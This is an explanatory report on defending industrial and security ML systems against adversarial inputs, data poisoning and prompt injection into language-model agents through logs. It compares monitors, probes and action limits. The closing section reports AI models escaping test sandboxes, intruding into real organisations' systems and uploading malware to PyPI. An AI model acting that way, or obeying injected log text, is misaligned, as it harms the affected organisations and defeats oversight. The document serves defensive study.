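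Tramèr argues that a classifier too slow to run is still relevant, because nobody knows how to make classifiers robust even by spending more computing time. The shortage seems to be of data. On CIFAR-10, existing methods can reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of the training images but do much worse on new ones. If a detector's results imply a slow classifier far better than any known, either the detector is an unnoticed breakthrough or its results are wrong.

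Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an alteration size where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem much better. One such detector is robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8 steps, and a comparable classifier is robust on 39% at 4 steps.

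The verifier from 2026 also passes the test. On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassifies 7% of clean images, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the verifier misses 61% of the altered images. Tramèr's method subtracts all three from 100%, which leaves 27%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at half the distance, so the verifier's result is believable, and the theorem does not rule out much better detectors.

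### Does infrastructure make detection easier?

Attackers have less freedom to alter infrastructure data than to alter photographs. *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* stresses that an altered network flow must be one a network can transmit and must still do what the attacker wants. False sensor readings must be consistent with the plant's physical process. A plant can reject inputs that violate these network or physical constraints, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from.

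Tramèr's proof still holds if only valid inputs count, because the search can skip the invalid ones. But the classifier it implies may be less surprising when few changes are valid. A classifier that resisted every small change to a photo would be a breakthrough, but one that resisted every valid change to a message with three adjustable fields might be ordinary. High detection rates are therefore more believable for tightly constrained inputs.

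The rules help less than they seem to, though, because an attacker can know them too. The false grid data that Liu and colleagues described satisfies the grid equations exactly. An attacker can also change a malicious flow or program in any way that keeps it working, which allows more freedom than a limit of 8 colour steps would. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that adversarial inputs reduced intrusion detectors' F1 scores by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder scans a network for targets, but by only 0.04% for another category. Models with higher accuracy on normal data tended to be less robust, so a plant that chose the most accurate model might get one that was easier to fool.

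An attacker without access to the plant's network might put a printed pattern in front of a camera's lens instead of altering every pixel. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover such patches, because the usual measure of their size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore gives defenders no reason to be optimistic or pessimistic about detecting them.

Independent sensors weaken the pessimistic result most. Suppose the pump room has a float switch in its floor drain as well as a camera. An attacker who makes the puddle disappear from the photo must also tamper with the switch, which they may be unable to do if it is on a separate network. The theorem still applies to the camera and switch together, but the robust classifier it implies can be built without a breakthrough in machine learning, because it can ignore the camera and read the switch.

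This only works if the second sensor can detect the same event. A float switch would miss a leak that sprayed a control cabinet without reaching the drain. For a program file that might be malicious, the second measurement could be to run it on an isolated computer and watch what it does.

The theorem also assumes the worst case. If a detector isn't robust, a successful alteration exists, but the attacker still has to find it. An attacker who can't test inputs on the plant's model has to guess, and a wrong guess may set off an alarm. The attacker can instead train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one. Carlini and Wagner defeated detectors this way too, without access to the trained detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes the same risk for network intrusion detectors.

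Secrecy probably protects a dosing model trained on one plant's private records better than it protects a commercial security product, which an attacker can buy and practise on. But it is hard to know how much secrecy protects either one, and that protection could end without warning if someone stole the model or its training data.

### Defences built for industrial systems

*RADIANT* (Khan, Wali and Farrukh, 2025) presents an input check for industrial intrusion detectors. According to Texas A&M Engineering, RADIANT sits in front of an existing detector, rebuilds the incoming data with an autoencoder and flags inconsistencies for further inspection. The plant doesn't have to retrain its detector, which saves money and may avoid disruption. The university says that RADIANT improves accuracy while keeping false alarms low, but gives no figures for either. Its list of future research includes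 tests against attackers who know how RADIANT works, and trials in plants to measure detection delays and the effect on operators.

Other research gives reason to expect a large drop in those tests. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* argues that large reconstruction models may rebuild subtly altered data almost as well as normal data, leaving little error to detect. Erba and colleagues' concealment attacks sharply reduced the recall of autoencoders. Those autoencoders read sensor data, while RADIANT is meant for intrusion detection, so the size of the drop could differ. RADIANT's main claimed advantage may also be a weakness, because nearly all of the verifier's success came from training on attacks aimed at it.

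The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data. *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* calls it the most effective and widespread defence, but warns that unrealistic examples can make a model worse at handling normal traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, an adversarially trained ensemble was more robust than the other defences tested. But the attacks were generated using a substitute model, so the result doesn't show how the ensemble would perform against direct attacks.

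Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) train a detector against something closer to an informed attacker. In their framework for industrial control systems, an attacking program learns by trial and error to find new ways into a digital twin of the plant, and an ensemble detector repeatedly trains on the attacks the program discovers. But if the program stops finding weaknesses, it may have searched badly, and the twin may not match the plant. An independent team that knew the detector's design and tried other kinds of attack would be a harder test.

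## How can an attacked model be told from one that has merely drifted?

A model can start giving bad answers even though every input passes its checks. The waterworks' dosing model might recommend too little coagulant because the river has changed since engineers trained it, or because someone has tampered with the model or its data. Retraining fixes the problem if the river has changed, but can make it worse if someone has tampered, because the model may learn from the attacker's data.

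*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, distinguishes feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. More algae in the river would cause feature drift. A weaker coagulant from a new supplier would cause concept drift, because the same water would need a higher dose.

### Watching the outputs

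A control chart tracks a quantity over time and raises an alarm when it leaves set limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest this kind of check for an AI system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. At the waterworks, a better quantity to chart than the AI's recommended dose is the gap between that dose and the one in the reference table that operators used before they had the AI. Charting the recommended dose alone would work poorly because every storm raises it. If the gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per litre, limits of 6 either way flag about 0.27% of normal recommendations. With a recommendation every five minutes, that is a little under one false alarm a day.

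The table uses the same sensor readings as the AI, so if an attacker falsifies the turbidity reading, both doses fall and the gap stays small. The chart can reveal a changed model but not false inputs. A turbidity meter after the settling tanks would show that the dose was wrong, but only after the badly treated water reached it. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), charts of prediction error also detect gradual drift late, because the error may rise only after the process has changed.

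The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes how monitors can use the model's own uncertainty or a second model when the right answers are unavailable. Uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and checking this can take weeks. Suppose the dosing model gives a range that should contain the correct dose 90% of the time. At one laboratory test a day, staff need seven weeks to collect about 50 results, of which about 45 should fall within the range. If only 38 do, the model is overconfident, since a calibrated model would produce so few less than 1% of the time.

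### A test for a changed distribution

A chi-squared test can compare recent outputs with older ones. The waterworks first takes a large, trusted record of doses from the same season in earlier years and divides it into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the doses. It then counts how many of 100 recent recommendations fall in each range. The test, like CUSUM, needs independent samples, so the recommendations are six hours apart. If $O_i$ is the observed count in range $i$ and $E_i$ the expected count, the score is

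$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

| Dose (mg per litre) | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | 25 | 38 | 6.76 |
| 18 to 24 | 25 | 27 | 0.16 |
| 24 to 31 | 25 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Above 31 | 25 | 15 | 4.00 |

The total is 11.92. With four ranges, the threshold is 11.34 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 16.27 for 0.1%, so the test raises an alarm at the 1% setting but not at 0.1%. Each test needs 100 recommendations, which take 25 days to collect, so even the 1% setting should cause only about one false alarm every seven years. In practice, an unusually dry summer would also set off the alarm.

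The alarm means the doses have fallen, which would be correct if the river were clearer. The next step is to run the same test on the inputs. If they have changed too, the model may be responding properly to a real change in the river, or to false readings. If they have not, the model itself has probably changed. A quicker way to check the model is to keep a few hundred old inputs with its original answers and run those inputs through it again. An unchanged model should give the same answers, so a difference means someone or something has altered the model or its software.

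Neither check catches every problem. With the weaker coagulant, the treated water would get worse while the inputs, the doses and the stored answers all stayed the same, so the waterworks would have to measure the treated water. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) makes the same point about network traffic, where drift can make a detector's decisions wrong without changing the data's distribution.

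### Drift alarms as evidence of poisoning

Some drift detectors raise an alarm when a model's errors become more frequent. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether such alarms reveal poisoning. They trained five models to detect intrusions in a network of internet-connected devices, updating each model as data arrived. In some runs they gave training samples the wrong labels, and in others they added noise to the readings.

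Four of the five models triggered drift alarms without any poisoning, up to 13 per run. Poisoning sometimes reduced the number. One model went from 13 alarms to none when 40% of its training samples were noisy. In another run at that level, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. That figure is hard to interpret, because if the alarms and the poisoned samples came from the same stream, chance should have produced about ten matches. The alarms without poisoning are firmer evidence that little can be inferred about the cause of a drift alarm from the alarm itself.

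### Evidence that separates an attack from drift

Events that coincide with a change are usually more informative than its speed. If doses fall as the spring floods recede, drift is likely. An attack becomes more plausible if they fall on the day someone installed a new model file or logged in remotely at night, though the new file may just be faulty.

Natural changes tend to affect all sensors that measure physically related quantities. Muddy water raises turbidity at the intake and at the next waterworks upstream, and a storm often changes conductivity and temperature as well. An attacker with limited access may change only the readings from sensors on one controller, but a failed power supply in that controller may do the same. This pattern is therefore more useful for ruling out a change in the river than for proving an attack.

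An independent measurement shows whether a sensor's readings are accurate. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. If a hand-held meter shows muddy water while the intake sensor shows clear water, the sensor or its signal is at fault, and the river has not changed. Maintenance records may then explain the difference. They can also explain concept drift, for example if they show that the plant received a different coagulant.

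Checking the model file gives the clearest evidence. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the running model's hash differs from the one recorded at approval, and nobody has authorised an update, drift cannot explain the difference. The recorded hash must be stored where an attacker can't alter it. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the waterworks approved, so a model that learned from poisoned data before approval will pass.

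One of these clues is rarely enough to identify an attack, because drift is so much more common, but several can be combined. Suppose one in 200 drift alarms comes from an attack. A clue that is 20 times as likely in an attack as in ordinary drift raises the probability of an attack to about one in 11. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about two in three.

### Detectors trained on contaminated data

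The anomaly detector is a model too, and most detectors learn what is normal from records that engineers assume contain no attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured what happens when that assumption is wrong. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT data after adding randomly chosen attack samples, adding the attack samples closest to average normal operation, or adding noise to some of the normal samples. The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They kept the data for setting thresholds and for the final test clean.

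The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its largest loss under any of the 12 combinations.

| Detector | What it scores | F1, clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 readings in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the nearby training samples are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training samples | 0.874 | 0.674 |
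| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest training sample | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each reading is by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from large groups of samples | 0.754 | 0.182 |
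| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the sample | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Small amounts of contamination caused much of the drop in performance. Adding random attack samples equal to 1% of the normal data, or about 46 minutes for every 77 hours, cut the angle-based detector's F1 from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. Noise had little effect, but the study tested only one noise level.

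The detectors that compare a sample with its closest neighbours lost the most, probably because a few attack samples in the training data are enough to make similar attacks look normal. PCA and the histogram summarise the whole training set, so a small share of attack samples changes them less.

The study may exaggerate the neighbour-based detectors' losses. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording at random, so a contaminating sample and a test sample could come from the same attack, recorded seconds apart. The results therefore apply better to an attacker who repeats a recorded attack than to one who tries a new one. But the contamination was fairly crude, and an attacker who designed it for a particular detector might do more harm.

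### Retraining and the moving baseline

Regular retraining gives a patient attacker a way to shift the detector's baseline for normal behavior. The waterworks' tank balance had the same weakness because it was reset to the measured level every day. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) warns that natural change can also hide an attack in greenhouses, where detectors are retrained to follow the seasons and plant growth. That warning comes from an analysis of possible threats, not an experiment.

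Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that retraining a detector only on data that caused no alarm isn't enough to protect it from poisoning. Their simulated attacker could falsify one sensor and knew everything about the detector, an autoencoder. When the detector examined two readings at a time, poisoning hid all seven SWaT attacks they tried.

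In a later study, *Practical Evaluation of ICS Attack Detectors Poisoning*, Kravchik et al. poisoned a detector in a simulated chemical plant before each of four attacks that shut the plant down. Without poisoning, the attacks caused 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts. After four to 11 stretches of poisoned data, three of the attacks caused no alerts. The other caused 71, but these came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

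These figures make the attacker's task look easier than it is. In many of the first study's tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as the detector's original training set. It also mattered whether the attacker knew the type of detector. When Kravchik et al. used poison designed for the autoencoder against a different type of neural network, it did not hide the attack in any test, although it did shrink the residuals.

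### What the safeguards cost

A site can keep a set of clean reference data out of retraining and use it to test every new version of the detector. The set should include recorded or simulated attacks as well as normal operation. A test like this would have exposed the collapse of the neighbour-based detectors before anyone put them into service. This approach reduces accuracy very little, but it shows only whether the detector still finds the kinds of attack in the set.

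Using old reference data as the baseline itself has greater drawbacks. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitoring for coordinated attempts to copy an AI model by sending it many questions. The monitor caught 95% of campaigns that began abruptly but only 12% of those that built up while it was learning what was normal. Freezing the baseline in the early weeks raised the 12% to 44%, with a false-positive rate of 5.2%, but sharply reduced detection in later weeks. Old baselines can also fail without an attacker. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two SWaT recordings from different dates, between which the plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless.

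Requiring a person to approve new training data delays every update, and the detector becomes less accurate in the meantime. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured this loss of accuracy for a detector of messages that try to make chatbots break their rules. Without updates, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it missed about 27 times as many attacks. Retraining with labels checked by people worked best but was expensive.

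Holding new data before retraining helps because evidence of an attack often arrives late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns fraud detection, warns that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone discovers the contamination. If the waterworks held new data for 30 days, laboratory results and maintenance records could expose some false readings before retraining, but the detector's newest training data would always be at least 30 days old.

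Automatic screening is faster than human approval but misses a lot. In simulated robots, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a CUSUM check on new training data caught 40% of the more aggressive poisoning at a false-positive rate of 6%, and less of the subtler kind. *AI Data Security*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping training data in a cryptographically signed database that only accepts additions, and stopping training if the signature check fails. This prevents an attacker from changing historian records unnoticed, but it doesn't detect readings that were false when they arrived.

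Engineers can also make the detector harder to poison. Kravchik and colleagues had it examine longer stretches of data, which usually forced the attacker to supply more poison. Detection on SWaT became slightly worse, with F1 falling from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, but could cause more false alarms. Another defense was to run two detectors together, one with a short window and one with a long window. In one test, the attacker needed 62 poison samples against the pair, compared with eight and five against the separate detectors.

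Choosing a sturdier type of detector also involves a trade-off. In Ozbek and colleagues' results, PCA scores 0.068 lower than the LSTM autoencoder with clean data but loses far less in the worst case. If contamination always caused those worst-case losses, PCA would do better on average when the chance of contamination is above about 17%. This is only a rough guide, because the study scored the LSTM autoencoder on sequences and PCA on single samples.

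Adversarial training carries a bigger risk. Nwokoye and colleagues added deliberately corrupted copies of samples to each training batch. When the copies were wrongly labelled, one model's F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.006 without any attack, probably because the defence itself had poisoned the model. When the copies were noisy instead, another model's F1 rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.952.

If poisoning gets through anyway, the site can roll back to an earlier version. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to establish a known good state so that they can tell when to restore from a backup. Restoring the model file alone may not be enough. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that some detectors keep old samples and reuse them in every update, so a single corruption carries into later versions of the model.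 The waterworks would then also have to restore the samples it held before the poisoning began. If the attacker worked slowly, that date may be uncertain, and going back three months to be safe would discard what the detector had correctly learned about the river since then.

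## How can language-model agents in security and operations be monitored?

An attacker usually needs access to a detector's training data to poison it, but can mislead a language-model agent through prompt injection with a single line in a log. A monitor therefore has to check what the agent reads as well as what it does.

### What the agents do

An operations agent starts work when an alert arrives, when someone files a ticket, or at set times. It requests telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and readings that a system reports about itself, and may run commands to investigate further. After several rounds of this, it gives a diagnosis and proposes a fix, such as restarting a service or installing a different version of a program. Depending on the organisation, either a person or an agent then carries out the fix.

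Agents in a SOC work in much the same way. They sort alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses, which is attractive where analysts receive far more alerts than they can check. The agent at the imaginary waterworks can only close alerts or pass them on, but one wrongly closed alert may be enough for an intruder to succeed.

### Text from outsiders

Telemetry is an untrusted input even when nobody has tampered with the logging system, because outsiders can write some of the text it records. If someone tries to log in to the waterworks' remote-access page, the log records whatever they typed as a username, which could be an instruction to the agent. The text stays in the evidence even though the login fails. Requested web addresses and email subjects reach the logs in the same way. A numeric reading, such as turbidity, can't contain an instruction, although it may be false.

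*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that an outsider with no special access could get operations agents to choose a harmful fix in 90% of 180 trials.

Decoys can make the problem worse because they attract attackers, whose text can then reach the model through the logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a prototype agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy folder in cloud storage, where the provider logs file names exactly as the visitor wrote them. The paper proposes separating the fields in each record that the provider generates, such as the account, from those the visitor supplies. Software would shorten the visitor's fields and mark them as data before the model read them, and would never use them to group events. The prototype follows only the rule about grouping events.

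### Replacing untrusted fields

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, goes further by removing the outsiders' text. This works because most log entries follow a fixed pattern in which only a few fields vary.

1. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless marker word through every public entry point it can find, such as login forms and search boxes.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
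3. A language model writes a template for each affected type of entry and labels the untrusted field, for example as a username.
4. While the agent is running, the tool compares new telemetry with the templates and replaces each untrusted value with its label and a number.

At the waterworks, the agent would receive a record of a failed login for "username-12", whatever the person had typed. The same value always gets the same replacement, so the agent can still detect 300 failed logins for one username. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

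When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the same attacks with the defence switched on, none succeeded. This result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the defence could do. Such an attacker would look for a field that the marker never reached, or for entries too irregular to fit a template. The defender has an advantage in finding these gaps because they can inspect the software, but a waterworks would probably have to repeat the setup whenever an update changed its logs.

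The defence seems to have little effect on normal work. An agent solved 18 of 36 test runs without it and 17 with it. However, the test was not very sensitive, because it used only 12 tasks based on two kinds of fault. The agent failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown a loss in performance.

The loss might be larger in a SOC than in the test, where neither fault was an attack. When an intruder tries to break into a database through a web address, the evidence is in the address, and replacing it would hide the attack from the agent. To avoid this, a conventional detector could examine the original text and give the agent only its result, such as "matches a known database attack".

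### Defences that keep the text

If the agent needs the original text, its designers can try to stop it from following instructions in that text. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compared four ways of doing this. They put four types of prompt injection into made-up security logs and asked a model to classify each log as malicious or harmless, summarise it, and recommend a response. Each combination of attack, defence and task included 120 malicious logs.

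The first setup was a prompt with no defence. The second put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth dropped the filter and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers. An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious log harmless, left the attack out of a summary or played it down, or advised doing nothing.

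The average success rate fell at each step, but an attacker may use a better-than-average attack, so the last three columns give the success rate of the best attack for each job.

| Defence | Average of all attacks | Best attack, classifying | Best attack, summarising | Best attack, recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
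| Labels and phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages look better partly because one of the four attack types never worked. Against the most effective attack, fixed answers did no better overall than the phrase filter, and for classification they did worse. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the injected text has already influenced the model's judgement before the model picks an answer from the list. Many of the individual rates are uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between them mean little.

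Summaries are the hardest output to check. With the plain prompt, the most successful attack rarely made the model label the log "benign", but 96% of the summaries omitted or downplayed the attack. A monitor that checked only for a "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Pasquini and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-4.1, which chose the harmful fix in 82% of trials even in the more careful of their two agent designs. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026, so the exact percentages and the ranking of the defences may not hold for current agents.

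### Where to place a monitor

None of these defences is reliable enough to use alone, so operators also need to detect when one has failed. They can look for signs of failure in four main places.

| Place | What the monitor examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Logs and alerts before the agent reads them | Misleading text can look ordinary |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers as it processes the text | Requires access to the inside of the model |
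| Proposed actions | Each command before it runs | A permitted action can still be the wrong one |
| Effects | Changes to computers, the network or the plant | The harm may already have begun |

Monitors in the first three places can stop an action before it happens. A monitor of the action's effects usually detects a problem later, but it works even if nobody foresaw how the agent would go wrong.

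### Checking incoming text

The simplest checks don't involve a language model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether each field has the expected type and length. A sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false" is suspicious regardless of its content. These checks can't always identify an attack in a field such as a username, which is supposed to contain text. The paper also recommends recording where each piece of text came from, which helps investigators find the source after an incident.

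A language model can also judge whether the text contains an injection. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 log entries with planted prompts and 1,000 normal ones. A 14-billion-parameter model caught 25% of the planted prompts when simply asked to classify the entries. When the same model ran inside a standard set of guardrails, with more detailed instructions, it caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of the 1,000 normal entries.

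The guardrails raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because an entry that passes needs three runs of the model to check the text, analyse it and check the answer. If the waterworks' agent handled 500 entries a day, the guardrails would take about two hours of computing and wrongly block one entry every two days. That would be acceptable for sorting alerts, but the guardrails would be far too slow for anything that has to act within a control cycle.

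To save time, Koutidis and colleagues used a smaller model to screen entries and send only suspicious ones to the full guardrails. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of planted prompts caught also fell, to 58%. Adding a rule-based filter to the full guardrails was more useful because it caused no noticeable delay and raised the share caught slightly, to 95%, by detecting disguised characters and similar tricks.

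These detection rates may be too optimistic, because most of the planted prompts came from public collections and nobody adapted them to the guardrails. When Pasquini and colleagues ran three existing injection detectors against attacks tailored to operations agents, two caught none of the attacks and the third caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text, so a SOC that looked only at false alarms would have thought they worked well.

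Filters that use little computing power also have a theoretical limit. In 2025, Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects cannot in general recognise every harmful prompt. Roughly, an attacker can write a prompt whose meaning emerges only after a calculation that the model has enough computing power to finish and the filter does not. The proof shows that such prompts exist for some models, but not how often a real filter will encounter one. It also applies only to filters that try to tell harmful text from harmless text, so it does not cover AIOpsShield, which replaces everything in an untrusted field.

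### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful. In the simplest kind, if $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the score is a weighted sum:

$$z_t = w^{\mathsf T} \psi_t + b$$

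Engineers find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training on labelled examples. Single tokens can score high by chance, so the monitor smooths the scores with a running average:

$$s_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, s_{t-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives more weight to earlier tokens. The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Ball and colleagues' proof doesn't obviously rule out a good probe, since a probe can use what the large model has already computed.

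Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor to detect requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score combines the probe's and classifier's scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correct alarms, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05% if nearly all queries were harmless. The monitor used about 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous system. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

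Google DeepMind's results are closer to a SOC's problem because they concern requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with using the whole model as a monitor. The table shows the probe they selected for further tests.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
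| False positives, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations of several turns | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 42% | 21% |

The probe did about as well as the full model on short prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the difference was within the margin of error.

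The false-positive rate on harmless security questions matters more to a SOC than the rate on coding prompts, because nearly everything its agent reads is about attacks. At a rate of 6.7%, a monitor checking 500 entries a day would raise more than 30 false alarms. The threshold also suits a public chatbot, where false alarms on ordinary prompts annoy many users, so a SOC would have to set its own.

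An agent may read thousands of log lines at once, and inputs this long are also difficult to monitor. A probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few harmful words hardly changed the average. Using the highest score of any single token avoids this problem, but one probe that did this flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because in a prompt of up to a million tokens, some are likely to score high by chance. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which reduced false positives on long prompts to 1.2%.

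Anthropic and Google trained these probes to recognise people asking for dangerous help. A probe for log injection would need its own training examples, and the published error rates might not apply to it. The operator also needs access to the model's activations. A utility that runs an open model on its own servers has this access, but one that rents a model over the internet usually depends on the provider's monitors.

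### Limiting what the agent can do

Checks on actions can work even if the agent has been completely misled. Koutidis and colleagues let their agent choose only from a fixed list of actions: block a network address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that staff have prepared. The agent picks the action and its target, such as the address to block, but can't write commands itself.

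Separate software checks that the action the agent chose is on the list of allowed actions and that the target has the right format. It builds the command from a template and scans the result for dangerous characters before sending it. It also limits how often an action can be repeated and stores every command with the agent's reasons and the outcome for staff to audit.

To test the system, Koutidis and colleagues staged three kinds of attack, which produced 54 alerts. The agent proposed 41 actions, each between 19 and 58 seconds after the alert. In the first, a password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals to block the attacker's address were correct. In the second, the agent rightly proposed to stop a malicious program but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The format check would have rejected that command.

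The third attack used a valid account, so the right response was to disable the account. The agent instead proposed four times to block the attacker's address. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the list of permitted actions, because blocking an address was on it. But the block would still have left the account open to anyone who logged in from another address. The claim that the list kept the agent's mistakes from doing harm also rests partly on the study's design, since every action needed human approval and none was carried out.

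The test used ordinary computers. In a plant, some permitted actions could be dangerous. An agent allowed to block an attacker's address could also block the SCADA server's, because the two have the same format. If injected text caused it to do so, operators could lose the ability to monitor the process. The waterworks would therefore need a second list, of equipment that the agent may never act on.

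A fixed list of allowed actions helps least with an agent that sorts alerts, because the list has to include closing an alert, which is what an intruder wants. Checking a random sample is a weak safeguard, because a person who reviews 5% of the closed alerts has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model should have to cite the specific fields that support a harmless verdict, and should recommend no action only if software can verify the evidence. The waterworks could, for instance, let the agent close an alert as routine maintenance only if the maintenance schedule listed the work.

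### The 2026 test incidents

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker misleading them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

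Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. Anthropic found them on 24 July, a day after it began reviewing about 141,000 test runs. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

A fourth incident, from January, took even longer to find. The first search missed the records that contained it, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. The company then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

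One outside monitor did react quickly. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the program after about an hour, without needing to know that an AI was responsible. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used a password or key stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

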